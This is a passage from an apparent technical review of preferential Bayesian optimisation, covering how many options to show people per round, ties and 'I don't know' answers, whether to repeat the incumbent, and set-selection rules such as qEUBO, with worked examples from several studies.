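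The researchers collected data from 635 people and kept 360. They removed people who answered implausibly fast, gave inconsistent personal details or did not meet other quality criteria. This is normal for an online study, but if larger sets make people stop paying attention and click through, the exclusions may have hidden that effect.

### Did lists lead to better results?

Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distances when a system can ask only a few questions, and pairs when quick decisions matter most. They base the first recommendation largely on utility. They write that ranking with distances produced significantly higher utility than all five other interfaces in both tasks, but their table of coefficients only partly supports this claim.

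Utility means the ratings people gave or, where they chose or ranked instead, the latent utility that the surrogate model inferred. The table below shows how far each interface was above or below ranking with distances.

| Interface | Measure | Text | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one | People's ratings | −0.078 | −0.123 |
| Rating four | People's ratings | −0.042 (not significant) | −0.183 |
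| Choosing between two | Inferred utility | **+0.229** | −0.170 |
| Ranking four, no ties | Inferred utility | −0.007 (not significant) | −0.061 |
| Ranking four, ties allowed | Inferred utility | −0.024 (not significant) | −0.062 |

For photos, every coefficient is negative and significant, as the researchers write. For text, three of the five differences are not significant, and pairs do much better than ranking with distances. The plus sign on the coefficient for pairs could be a misprint, since a minus sign would fit the written conclusion. Even if it is, ranking with distances would have beaten only two of the other five interfaces for text.

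Inferred utility is also a doubtful way to compare interfaces. It is the surrogate model's estimate of how much the person likes an option, and it depends on the answers the model receives. Ranking four options gives the model several comparisons per round, while choosing from a pair gives it one, so the model could infer different utilities for two photos that people like equally. The ratings have a similar problem, because a step labelled "excellent" need not mean the same as a position on a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

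Measured results differed little between pairs and ranking with distances. The summaries people reached with the two interfaces did not differ significantly in how well they matched a human-written one, and their lengths differed by about one word. None of the five colour measures for photos differed significantly either, but these measure only how much a photo had changed, which is not necessarily how much it had improved.

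The satisfaction figures also conflict. For text, the paper reports an average of 64 out of 100 for pairs and 74 for ranking with ties, but the models in its table imply the reverse order, with about 69 for pairs and 59 for ranking. For photos, the models imply 58 for pairs, 60 for ranking with distances and 64 for ranking with ties. It would be unwise to choose a set size from these numbers.

Lists most clearly improved how people felt about their answers. For photos, people who ranked with distances rated the clarity of their feedback at 83 out of 100 on average, compared with 69 for those who chose between two. There was no such difference for text.

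There is solid evidence that pairs are the quickest format, especially for photos, but only weak evidence that lists lead to better results. However, this study was poorly suited to detecting a benefit that takes more than a few rounds to appear.

### Ties and "I don't know"

A person who calls two photos equally good has compared them and found no difference that matters, while someone who answers "I don't know" may be unable to judge them at all. Either answer could be a sign that a set is too difficult, and counting these answers would be a convenient way for a system to detect that, if it worked.

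Ou and colleagues report that people expressed significantly more ties when they ranked four options than when they chose between two, but ties were rarer in the lists relative to the number of pairs on screen. Four options form six pairs, so people ranking them had six chances per round to report a tie, compared with one for people choosing between two. According to the fitted models, people who could rank with ties reported about twice as many ties as people with pairs for text, and about four times as many for photos.

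The layout also affects how many ties people report. Both groups saw four photos, but people who ranked with distances reported about four times as many ties as people who ranked with ties allowed. In the ranking with ties allowed, the interface automatically closed any gaps between positions. Ranking with distances used a five-step scale, where two decent photos could both be rated "good" without the person having compared them closely.

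People partly use "I don't know" as a substitute for a tie. For text, they used it about six times as often when the ranking did not allow ties. Many of them presumably knew that two summaries were equally good and had no other way to say so. Forcing people to rank every option therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, and it makes its cause harder to identify.

People shown pairs of photos answered "I don't know" about seven times as often as people using one of the list formats, which involved ranking four photos with distances. If larger sets left people more unsure, the lists should have drawn this answer more often. Seeing four photos at once may help people work out what they like. But the five-step scale may also have made it easier to express a lukewarm opinion, so the difference can't be attributed to set size alone.

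The earlier study of expertise by Ou and colleagues supports the distinction between "I don't know" and a tie. Its 60 participants all ranked four options per round, for text, photos or simplified 3D models. With 3D models, novices answered "I don't know" more often than experienced participants did. With photos, experienced participants reported more ties. Both results fit the view that "I don't know" reflects a lack of knowledge and a tie reflects a considered judgement, although each comparison involved only 13 or 14 people.

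Experienced participants also decided faster than novices with photos and 3D models, so the same four options were less work for them. But they were less satisfied at the end, and they continued for more rounds with photos. The two groups' results were almost the same on the quality measures. A system could offer experienced users larger sets because they decide faster, but this would not necessarily make them more satisfied with the outcome.

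In the interface study, Ou and colleagues discarded ties and "I don't know" answers before updating the surrogate model for choices and rankings, because the model could not represent them. Discarding these answers affects pairs more than lists. When someone finds two photos equally good, the round provides no information if only those two were shown, but a set of four still provides the other five comparisons. The usual calculations of information per answer omit this advantage of lists, which should grow as the search narrows to similar options.

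Using the ties would be better still. Two options that a person can't separate probably have similar utilities, and *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* expresses this as a just-noticeable difference. Ou and colleagues suggest that the acquisition rule could treat ties as a signal to stop refining a region. They are less sure how to use "I don't know", which could be a reason to avoid a region or, for creative work, to explore it further.

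Rajagopalan and colleagues found the same problem in MultiBO. Some searches stalled when the images were already fairly close to the target and the person had to choose between equally good or equally bad ones. Their system lets people pick several images, which helps when several are equally good but not when none is an improvement.

### How long people keep going

The 50 rounds of the MultiBO test are far more than people completed in a study that let them choose when to stop. In *The Human in the Infinite Loop* (Ou and Buschek, 2022), people rated versions of a 3D model to reduce its polygon count without spoiling its appearance. In the laboratory, 20 people completed 200 searches, which averaged 5.1 rounds and never exceeded 11. Two professional artists who used the system at work for three months completed 549 searches, averaging 4.1 rounds.

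The case for larger sets is stronger when people give so few answers than in a long session, provided larger sets don't make people stop even sooner. None of these studies tested whether they do by varying the set size while keeping the type of answer the same.

People sometimes stopped for reasons other than finding what they wanted. Satisfaction was 48.5% in the laboratory and only 11.9% among the two artists, even though the models that people rated highly were greatly simplified. One participant complained of no longer seeing any differences, another complained of having seen better results earlier, and a third changed their mind. More options per round might help the participant who had seen better results earlier if the extra places were used for earlier favourites, but would not help the one who saw no differences if the additional models looked the same.

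Time and the number of rounds are indirect measures of burden. In *NASA-TLX*, a standard questionnaire, people directly rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) uses it in a study of personalised vibrations, in which participants compare 40 pairs and then another 4 to check the result. Participants also state how confident they are in each choice, and the system records each question's expected information gain, so researchers can check whether the most informative questions are also the ones people find hardest. Because every question is a pair, researchers can't tell from this study how workload changes with K, but the same questionnaire would work for sets of four or six.

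A design tool can also show extra options without requiring an answer. *BO as Assistant* (Koyama and Goto, 2022) describes a tool that infers a designer's preferences as they move the sliders as usual. It shows three suggestions next to the current design. The designer can blend one in, ask for new ones or ignore them all, so an unhelpful suggestion takes no more than a glance. Koyama and Goto demonstrated the tool on photos, 3D shapes and materials but did not evaluate its usability, so it remains open whether designers find three optional suggestions less tiring than a compulsory choice.

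## Should the best option so far be shown again?

Koyama and Goto's design tool keeps the current design on screen beside its suggestions. In a system that asks for a choice in every round, repeating the best option so far leaves room for one fewer new option. It also makes the user's choice easier to predict, because that option is the most likely to win.

A click gives information only about differences in utility among the photos shown. If a set contains four new photos, the click indicates which of them is best, but not directly whether it is better than the user's favourite so far. If the set also includes that favourite, the user compares every new photo with it.

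### What the incumbent costs in information

Suppose a set contains the incumbent, with a 70% chance of winning, and three challengers with 10% each. The incumbent contributes 0.36 bits to the entropy of the answer and the challengers 1.00, so the answer carries at most 1.36 bits. Four evenly matched options would allow up to 2 bits.

The click answers two questions: whether any challenger beat the incumbent and, if so, which one. The total splits exactly between them.

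| Incumbent's chance | Each challenger's chance | Was it beaten? | By which? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0.81 | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| 85% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| 97% | 1% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

(Information in bits, for a set of four.)

When the incumbent has a 70% chance of winning, the user's choice gives slightly more information about whether it was beaten than if every photo were equally likely to win. All the lost information is about which new photo is best, which matters less if the incumbent usually wins. Showing four new photos instead could provide 2 bits, but only about how those photos compare with one another. To find out whether the winner beats the incumbent, the system would need another round or would have to trust the surrogate model.

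When the best option so far almost always wins, showing it again wastes much of the person's effort. If it wins 97% of the time, the person looks at four photos but provides only about a quarter of a bit of information.

### Champions and challengers

Many rules for choosing pairs combine a *champion*, the option with the highest estimated utility, with a challenger. In the smoke-animation study by Brochu and colleagues, the challenger was the animation with the highest expected improvement.

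The champion in that study was often new too, because the surrogate model can give its highest estimate to an untried setting. In each session, users saw about 14 different animations in roughly 17 places on screen, so only two or three places held repeats.

The study's gallery of four animations had no place reserved for the best animation so far. The system chose the animation with the highest expected improvement, adjusted its uncertainty as if the user had already judged that animation, and repeated this until the gallery was full. Users ended with an average error of 0.22 after 7.57 rounds, compared with 0.36 after 8.45 rounds with pairs. This suggests that a short search can work without reserving a place for the best option so far. It doesn't show that leaving that option out helps, because the gallery also showed twice as many animations at once.

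In *Systems for Personalization of Hearing Instruments* (Nielsen, 2015), hearing-aid users listened to music and compared each new setting with the one estimated to be best among those already tried. They moved a slider to show which they preferred and by how much. The system assigned the two settings to the two buttons at random, so that a habit of favouring one button would not favour the earlier setting.

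Astudillo and colleagues describe this rule as keeping the winner of the previous round, but in Nielsen's own account the champion is the setting with the highest estimate. The difference matters when people make mistakes. Suppose the champion is better than every challenger, but the person picks the worse option 10% of the time. A rule that keeps the last winner has an 88% chance of dropping the champion at least once in 20 rounds. A rule based on estimates uses all the earlier answers, so one mistaken click is less likely to displace a well-tested champion.

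Nielsen also corrected a flaw in ordinary expected improvement, which treats the champion's utility as a fixed number. This can make a near-copy of the champion look like a promising challenger, even though the two must have almost the same utility. The corrected rule uses the variance of the difference between them:

variance of difference = variance of challenger + variance of champion − 2 × covariance.

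Suppose the champion and two possible challengers each have a variance of 1. The first challenger is a near-copy, with the same estimated utility as the champion and a correlation of 0.99 with it. The second is different, with an estimate 0.5 lower and a correlation of 0.2 with the champion. Ordinary expected improvement gives the near-copy 0.40 and the different option 0.20, so it selects the near-copy. The corrected rule, which gives an exact copy zero, gives the near-copy 0.06 and the different option 0.29, so it selects the different option.

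Each person completed two searches. Nielsen then asked them to choose 20 times between the setting from one search and the standard one calculated from their hearing test. Eight of ten people significantly preferred the new setting when the search adjusted two parameters, and nine of ten did when it adjusted four. Of the two exceptions in the two-parameter study, one could not consistently tell the settings apart and the other kept switching between a richer sound and a more neutral one.

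These results show that people can use a search that keeps repeating the champion. Nielsen did not compare it with a search that left the champion out, so it is unclear whether repeating the champion helped.

### Which challenger is worth showing?

When two options are closely matched, the person's choice is hard to predict, but the system may still learn very little from it. *Efficient exploration in binary and preferential Bayesian optimization* (Fauvel and Chalk, 2021) separates two sources of this uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing the person's preferences, and more answers can reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the person's choices, and would remain even if the system knew their preferences perfectly.

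Let p be the challenger's chance of beating the champion. The system has only a rough idea of p, so the variance of the answer has two parts:

total variance = variance of p + average of p(1 − p).

The first part is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. Three challengers show the difference.

| What the system believes about p | Total | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
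| Either 10% or 90%, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Either 1% or 5%, equally likely | 0.0291 | 0.0004 | 0.0287 |

The first two contests are equally unpredictable, but only the second can teach the system anything about p.

Fauvel and Chalk's rule, the *Maximally Uncertain Challenge*, takes the option with the highest estimated utility as champion. It then selects the challenger with the largest epistemic variance, the second variance in the table. González and colleagues had already used this measure of exploration, but they approximated it by random sampling. Fauvel and Chalk derived a formula for it that a computer can evaluate quickly.

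The rule does not contradict the early experiment in which people needed about twice as many clicks when the system chose the most uncertain image. That system chose images by uncertainty about their utility, which can be large even for an option that will almost certainly lose.

Suppose the noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1. One challenger's utility is estimated to be 5 units below the champion's, with a standard deviation of 2. A second challenger's utility is estimated to equal the champion's, with a standard deviation of 1. The first challenger's utility is more uncertain, but the variance of p, the probability that the challenger beats the champion, is only 0.005 for the first and 0.083 for the second. The Maximally Uncertain Challenge therefore avoids options that are very unlikely to win, without a separate rule to exclude them.

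For larger sets, the rule keeps one champion and chooses all the challengers together. It sums the epistemic variance of every pair in the set, including pairs of challengers. In a set of four, three of the six pairs include the champion.

This version assumes that the person answers every pairwise comparison, six for a set of four and 45 for a set of ten. Fauvel and Chalk leave winner feedback to future work. The sum also ignores the overlap between comparisons, and in an example with 25 options the rule put some challengers in the set several times.

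### How well champion-based rules perform

Fauvel and Chalk compared nine rules for choosing pairs on 34 test functions, with 40 simulated searches of 80 rounds for each. On each function, a rule earned one point for each rival it outranked. Comparing seven of the rules shows how much the choice of each option in a pair matters.

| Rule | First option | Second option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximally Uncertain Challenge | Highest estimate | Most uncertain chance of beating the first | 141 |
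| Dueling UCB | Highest estimate | Highest total of estimate and a bonus for uncertainty | 141 |
| Nielsen's expected improvement | Highest estimate among options tried | Highest corrected expected improvement | 111 |
| Duel Thompson sampling (González and colleagues) | Random draw from plausible best options | Most uncertain chance of beating the first | 106 |
| Kernel self-sparring | Random draw from plausible best options | Another such draw | 66 |
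| Ordinary expected improvement | Highest estimate among options tried | Highest uncorrected expected improvement | 23 |
| Random | Random | Random | 21 |

Including the best option so far is clearly not enough, since ordinary expected improvement does this and did hardly better than random pairs. Fauvel and Chalk think it often paired an option with itself, the fault Nielsen corrected.

The most direct test of the champion's value compares the Maximally Uncertain Challenge with the rule of González and colleagues. Both rules choose the second option by the same measure, but only the Maximally Uncertain Challenge chooses the option with the highest estimate as the first. Its final result was significantly better on five functions and significantly worse on two, which is modest evidence for including the champion.

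The evidence for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is weaker. Dueling UCB tied for first place even though its bonus depends on ordinary uncertainty about utility. The score also exaggerates some gaps. The Maximally Uncertain Challenge led Nielsen's rule by 30 points, but its final result was significantly better on only two functions and worse on one. However, the significance test was strict and could have missed moderate differences.

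Fauvel and Chalk also tested sets of three over 30 rounds. Their rule scored 32, kernel self-sparring 22 and random sets 0. They attribute self-sparring's lower score to redundancy, since it chooses each option independently and may choose near-copies. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their rule's advantage comes from showing the champion again and how much from choosing the challengers together.

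All of these users were simulated, and 26 of the 34 functions had only two settings. The simulated users had no memory of earlier rounds, so seeing the champion again could not make it more or less appealing to them.

### Why batch expected improvement can stall

*Batch expected improvement* comes from ordinary optimisation, where a system measures several options at once. It scores a set by how far the set's best option is likely to exceed the incumbent's estimated utility, counting any shortfall as zero.

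If the system already knows the utility of the best option so far (the incumbent), including it again adds nothing to the score, because its utility cannot exceed the estimate. This makes sense in ordinary optimisation, where measuring the incumbent again would waste a trial. But in preference optimisation, comparing a new option with the incumbent is one of the main ways to find out how good the new option is.

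Astudillo and colleagues prove that this mistake can stop a search from improving, however many questions the person answers. Their counterexample has four options, shown in pairs. In the photo editor, these could be a poor photo with a utility of −1, an incumbent with a utility of 0, and two new photos. The first two utilities are known, and the new photos are known to be either both better than the incumbent or both worse.

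Suppose there is a 20% chance that the two new photos are good, with utilities of 1 and 0.5, and an 80% chance that they are bad, with utilities of −0.5 and −1. In both cases, the system cannot determine which is better.

- **Showing both new photos** scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, because one of them has a utility of 1 if they are good.
- **Showing the incumbent and one new photo** scores 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, because a good new photo is worth 0.75 on average.

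The system therefore shows the two new photos. The click indicates which of them is better, but not whether they are good or bad, because one beats the other by 0.5 in either case. The chance that they are good stays at 20%, so the system keeps showing the same two photos and recommending the incumbent. Average regret stays at 0.2 forever. Comparing either new photo with the incumbent would give some evidence of whether the new photos are good.

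Larger sets don't automatically solve this problem. Adding the incumbent to the two new photos leaves the score at 0.20, so the rule ranks the incumbent no higher than the poor photo for the third place.

The counterexample is artificial, but Astudillo and colleagues created a similar situation with Alpine1, a standard test function, using seven settings. Before the search began, they gave the system several comparisons between a near-optimal option and randomly chosen alternatives. This resembles a company trying to improve a product it already understands well. Batch expected improvement stalled, while their "expected best" rule, which keeps the best option so far when it is useful, continued to reduce regret.

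In their standard tests, which did not start with a well-known incumbent, batch expected improvement was generally the second-best rule. It performs well early on because the incumbent's estimated utility is still low and most promising sets are likely to exceed it. At that stage the two rules choose similar sets, but they diverge as the incumbent improves and the system becomes surer of its utility.

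This may also explain why the four-animation gallery worked without reserving a place for the best option so far. The gallery also used expected improvement, but its sessions averaged fewer than eight rounds, so the problem had little time to develop.

### When repetition could do harm

People may come to favour an option because they have seen it before. In experiments published in 1968, Robert Zajonc showed people unfamiliar words, characters and faces different numbers of times, and they gave higher ratings to the ones they had seen more often. A 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues found that liking tends to rise with repetition at first and later fall. Repeatedly showing the best option so far could therefore raise its ratings at first and lower them after many appearances.

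Habit could have a similar effect. In 1988, the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser reported that people chose an option more often when a question presented it as the status quo. Labelling the best option so far "your current favourite" could make people favour it in the same way.

The participants in these experiments were not searching for a particular result, so the experiments don't show how large the effect would be in a photo editor, but even a small effect could matter. If a challenger is better than the incumbent by 0.2 and the noise level λ is 0.5, the challenger should win 60% of the time under the softmax model. If familiarity adds 0.2 to the incumbent's apparent utility, the challenger should win only 50% of the time. Collecting more answers won't correct this error, because they all contain the same bias.

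Familiarity could also have affected Nielsen's final test. People had probably heard the recommended setting, or something close to it, many times during the search, but they may have heard the standard setting rarely or not at all. The strong preferences make it unlikely that familiarity explains the whole result, but the experiment cannot rule out that it contributed.

Showing the best option again can also cause *anchoring*, where the person judges the other options by how they differ from it. If every set includes a warm photo, a cool photo may look wrong beside it even if the person would like it on its own. The softmax model cannot represent this because it assumes an option's utility stays the same whatever else is on screen.

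Showing the best option again can also help detect when people change their objective during a search, which Ou and colleagues warn may happen even when people only compare pairs. If a long-standing favourite starts losing to photos that the model rates much lower, the person's objective may have changed. This is harder to detect if the system never shows the favourite again. After detecting a change, the system would still have to give recent answers more weight, which the standard model does not do.

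### How often to repeat it

Repeating the best option so far takes up half the places in a pair, a quarter in a set of four and a tenth in a set of ten. If the person remembers it, they can judge it faster than a new photo. Reusing an option also saves money when options are expensive to make, which is why *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* compares each new option with the previous one.

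The system can link new options to the incumbent through comparisons without showing the incumbent in every round. Suppose it has 12 new photos to test in sets of four. It could show the incumbent with three new photos in each of four rounds. Or it could show the new photos in three sets without the incumbent, then compare the three winners with the incumbent in a fourth round.

Both plans take four rounds and fill 16 places. The second shows the incumbent once instead of four times, so familiarity has less chance to build up. It also pits the incumbent against stronger challengers, because each has already beaten three other photos. This makes the final answer less predictable.

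But the second plan delays the most useful comparison. Under the first, one round can show that a new photo beats the incumbent, and the system can use that result to choose the next set. The first plan therefore suits a search that is still improving quickly. The second makes more sense once the incumbent has won several rounds in a row, provided the system compares the winners with it before making a recommendation.

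## How can a whole set be chosen to be most useful together?

Whether or not a set includes the incumbent, filling the other places with the photos that have the highest estimated utility works badly. If a warm, bright photo has the highest estimate, the runners-up will mostly be nearly as warm and bright. The value of showing a photo therefore depends on what else is in the set.

### The expected utility of the best option

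qEUBO, the rule that Astudillo and colleagues propose, scores the whole set at once. The name stands for "expected utility of the best option", with q for the set size:

qEUBO(x_1, …, x_K) = E[max(f(x_1), …, f(x_K))]

To calculate the score, the system draws many plausible utility curves from the surrogate model, records the utility of the set's best option on each curve, and averages the results. Lin and colleagues introduced the rule for pairs in 2022, and Astudillo and colleagues extended it to larger sets.

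For a pair, no sampling is necessary. If the two options have estimated utilities μ_1 and μ_2, standard deviations σ_1 and σ_2, and correlation ρ, then

E[max] = μ_1·Φ(z) + μ_2·Φ(−z) + s·φ(z),

where s² = σ_1² + σ_2² − 2ρσ_1σ_2 and z = (μ_1 − μ_2)/s. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, as before, and φ is the normal density. The quantity s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities.

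Suppose the incumbent has an estimate of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the score for four possible partners.

| Partner | Estimate | Standard deviation | Correlation with incumbent | E[max] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.03 |
| Equally good but unrelated | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Distant and uncertain | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.16 |
| Distant and probably bad | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 |

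The distant, uncertain photo gets the highest score even though its estimate is much lower than the near copy's. A partner raises the score only on the curves where its utility exceeds the incumbent's, and by the size of that difference. The near copy's utility rises and falls with the incumbent's, so it never exceeds it by much. qEUBO therefore spreads options out without a separate term for diversity. The last row shows that being different from the incumbent is not enough to raise the score.

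qEUBO reduces to Nielsen's corrected expected improvement if one place is fixed for the incumbent, but qEUBO itself does not reserve that place. If two unrelated new photos each had an estimate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.8, showing them together would score 1.35 and showing either with the incumbent would score 1.27, so qEUBO would leave the incumbent out. In the counterexample that makes batch expected improvement stall, qEUBO scores the two new photos at −0.20 and the incumbent with one new photo at 0.15, so it includes the incumbent and makes the comparison that the search needs.

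### The best shortlist is also the best question

A shop that shows a customer four laptops may want to sell one now or to learn what the customer likes. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that these goals don't conflict if the customer makes no mistakes and the shop will ask only one more question.

qEUBO measures a set's value as a *shortlist*, which is the expected utility of the option the person takes from it. The set's value as a *question* is the expected utility of the option the system recommends after the person answers, which need not be in the set. Astudillo and colleagues' version of the proof has three steps.

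1. **A set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a shortlist.** After the click, the system could simply recommend the clicked option, which is the best in the set. If it knows of something better elsewhere, it can recommend that.
2. **For every question, there is a shortlist worth at least as much.** For each of the K possible clicks, write down the option that the system would then recommend. Those K recommendations form a new set. Someone choosing from it directly gets the best of them, which is at least as good as the one the system would have picked.
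3. **The best shortlist is therefore a best question.** By step 2, no question is worth more than the best shortlist. By step 1, the best shortlist is worth at least that much as a question.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), Viappiani and Boutilier's longer journal version, illustrates this with a four-laptop example from earlier research. One laptop is very fast (speed 1, battery life 0.05), one has a very long battery life (speed 0.05, battery life 1), and two are compromises (speed 0.6, battery life 0.5; and speed 0.5, battery life 0.6). The customer is equally likely to care only about speed or only about battery life.

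| Pair shown | Value as a shortlist | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| The two compromises | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| One extreme and the compromise least like it | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The two extremes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compromises have the highest individual estimates, at 0.55 each against 0.525 for the extremes, but together they make the worst shortlist. The example also shows that the theorem works in one direction only. A customer's choice from any of these pairs would reveal which kind of customer they are, so the compromises make a perfect question even though they are a poor shortlist.

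This lets the system stop after any click. If it showed the best possible set and the person made no mistake, the clicked option is already the best recommendation. Viappiani and Boutilier proved a similar result for systems that have no probabilities and instead minimise the worst possible regret.

*Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, a short summary of the work, is subtitled "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!" This claim holds for a single question. In the theorem, information has value only through its effect on the next recommendation, so in a 20-round session the best first question may be one that makes a worse shortlist but allows better questions later.

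### What noise takes away

The equivalence still holds exactly for one kind of mistake, where the person picks each inferior option with the same small probability, however bad it is. The best shortlist of at most K options is then also the best question of at most K options. Sets with fewer than K options must be allowed because the person might now pick an added option by mistake, which can lower the set's value.

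Under the softmax model, mistakes depend on the gap between options, and the equivalence is only approximate. Astudillo and colleagues prove that the set chosen by qEUBO is worth at least as much as the best possible question with perfect answers, minus

λ·W((K − 1)/e),

where λ is the noise level and W is the Lambert W function, the inverse of w·e^w. The possible loss is about 0.28λ for two options, 0.60λ for four and 1.10λ for ten.

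The loss is limited because the person is less likely to make a mistake when the gap between the options is larger. If one of two photos is better by z, the person picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(z/λ)), so the average loss is z/(1 + e^(z/λ)). This is small when z is small, because the photos are nearly equal, and when z is large, because the person rarely picks the worse one. It peaks at z = 1.28λ, where the person picks the worse one 22% of the time. For larger sets, the loss is greatest when there is one good option among K − 1 equally inferior ones.

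At λ = 0.5, the limits are 0.14, 0.30 and 0.55 for two, four and ten photos. The limit for ten photos allows a loss larger than the 0.5 gap between the best and second-best photos in the first example of the softmax model. Actual losses are usually smaller than the limits. Across all pairs in a database of 187 rental flats, Viappiani and Boutilier found an average loss of 0.009 and a maximum of 0.024 at λ = 0.1, where the limit is 0.028.

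When noise is high, the pair qEUBO would choose may not be the most useful question. Another of their examples has five products with utilities between 0 and 1. qEUBO would choose the pair with the highest noise-free score. At λ = 0.1, that pair is also the most useful question, and it improves the final recommendation by 0.112 on average. At λ = 1, it improves the recommendation by only 0.010, while a different pair would improve it by 0.020. The guarantee allows a loss of 0.28 at λ = 1, which is far more than any question could gain, so it isn't useful in this case.

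Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, avoid the approximation for pairs. The *knowledge gradient* is the expected rise in the estimate of the best recommendation after one more answer, which is the value of a question as defined above. Earlier researchers had thought it too hard to compute with noisy comparisons. Wu and Gardner found an exact formula for the probit model. If x_1 beats x_2, the estimate for any option x becomes

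μ(x) + [φ(τ)/Φ(τ)] · Cov[f(x), f(x_1) − f(x_2)] / √(Var[f(x_1) − f(x_2)] + σ²),

where σ is the noise in the comparison and τ is the estimated difference between x_1 and x_2 divided by the same square root. The system works out the best recommendation after each of the two answers and weights them by how likely the answers are. In practice it searches for four options together, two to show and one to recommend after each answer.

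For the earlier pairs, if σ = 0.5 and the system can recommend only one of the two photos shown, the formula lowers the distant photo's score from 1.16 to 1.12. If that photo wins, its estimate rises from 0.6 to 1.33 and it becomes the recommendation. The near copy's score falls from 1.03 to 1.00, and the question is worthless because the system would recommend the incumbent whatever the answer. Even if the near copy wins, its estimate rises only to 0.99, while the incumbent's rises to 1.01 because the two are correlated.

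When answers are noisy, the pairwise version of qEUBO is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the exact value only after an allowance for noise is subtracted. Wu and Gardner describe it as a lower bound, but the near copy's qEUBO score is higher than its exact value.

The exact rule performed strongly in the paper's benchmark tests and often beat existing rules, though the paper also presents a case in which it does badly. The rule works only for pairs, and it relies on a surrogate model that is still an approximation.

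### What the convergence theorem covers

Astudillo and colleagues also prove that regret under qEUBO falls to zero faster than 1/n, where n is the number of answers. The proof tracks the system's uncertainty about how all the options rank. Each answer reduces this uncertainty, on average, by at least a fixed multiple of the chance that the current recommendation is wrong. Because the total uncertainty is finite, those chances must have a finite sum, even over an endless session.

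The theorem applies to pairs chosen from a finite list of options, and it requires the person to pick the better option with a probability that stays above 50% by some fixed margin, however similar the two are. This holds if the error rate is the same for every pair, or if no two options are closer in utility than some minimum gap. Neither condition holds for a Gaussian process combined with the softmax model, which Astudillo and colleagues use in their simulations, because two photos can be arbitrarily close in utility, and the probability of picking the better one can then be arbitrarily close to 50%. The theorem also doesn't cover sets of four, continuous sliders or the first 20 clicks, so it is better evidence that the rule has no built-in flaw than that the rule is quick.

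### Finding the set

Scoring a set is easy compared with finding the best one, because 506 options form 127,765 possible pairs and about 2.7 billion possible sets of four.

Viappiani and Boutilier build the set greedily, starting with the option that has the highest estimate and then repeatedly adding whichever option raises the set's score most. Building a set of four this way takes about 2,000 evaluations, compared with 2.7 billion to check every possible set. If answers are free of noise, a greedy set of K options scores at least 1 − ((K − 1)/K)^K of the optimum, which is 75% for pairs, 68% for sets of four and at least 63% for any size. This guarantee follows from *submodularity*, which here means that an option never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller set contained in it.

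In the laptop example, the greedy method picks a compromise first because it has the highest estimate, and ends with a pair worth 0.80 instead of 1.00. The percentages also depend on where the utility scale starts. Adding ten to every laptop's utility would turn 80% of the optimum into 98% without changing anyone's choices. Such percentages make sense when zero means "no use at all", but the latent utility in a photo editor has no such zero.

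*Query iteration*, their second method, applies step 2 of the proof repeatedly. It starts with any set, works out the best recommendation after each possible click, and uses those recommendations as the new set. Without noise, this can't make the set worse, either as a shortlist or as a question. It stops when the score no longer improves, though it may not have found the best set. The table gives average computing times.

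| Options available | K | Exact search | Greedy | Query iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 flats | 2 | 2.55 s | 0.06 s | 0.01 s |
| 187 flats | 3 | 97.95 s | 0.07 s | 0.01 s |
| 506 homes | 2 | 41.26 s | 0.06 s | 0.01 s |
| 506 homes | 7 | not run | 0.13 s | 0.03 s |

These times don't include updating the model of the person's preferences, which usually took under a second but took another 30 to 60 seconds every few answers.

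In simulations with pairs of flats and no noise, greedy sets did almost as well as exact ones, and both found the best flat in roughly 10 to 15 questions. With the 506 homes and high noise, query iteration did well, but the greedy method got stuck on an inferior home in a few of the 20 runs, which the noise-free guarantee evidently doesn't prevent.

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) also builds sets greedily, for a system that suggests steps people could take to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. The system is designed for noisy answers but maximises the noise-free score, relying on the limit on how much can be lost to noise.

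Sliders don't provide a list of options to search, so Astudillo and colleagues adjust all the options together. For four photos with five settings each, the computer tunes 20 numbers at once, from several starting points, to raise the average of the highest utility among the four.

None of these methods can choose the set size, K. Adding an option never lowers qEUBO, because the best of five options is never worse than the best of any four of them. When Viappiani and Boutilier instead scored greedily built sets of flats with noisy choices, the score peaked at eight options and then slowly fell, but it still left out the time it takes to look at the flats.

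### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling fills each place in the set separately. For each place, it draws a random utility curve from the current model and picks the option with the highest utility on that curve. An option's chance of being picked for a given place is therefore the probability, under that model, that it is the best option.

The method explores because the curves differ where the system is uncertain. Early in a session, four curves may peak at four very different photos. Later they tend to peak at the same photo, and the set fills with repeats. If one photo has a 70% chance of being best and three others have 10% each, four independent draws produce about two different photos on average, and there is a 24% chance that all four are the same. With continuous sliders, the set fills with near copies instead of exact repeats.

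Redrawing whenever an option repeats would fix this for a list of options. Viappiani and Boutilier do something similar to create starting sets for query iteration. They start with the option with the highest estimate, then repeatedly draw a random utility function and add the best option under it, rejecting the draw if an option already in the set is at least as good.

Thompson sampling is simple because it doesn't score sets, but this also means it can't account for how the options work together or how much the person's answer would reveal.

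### Asking where the best option is

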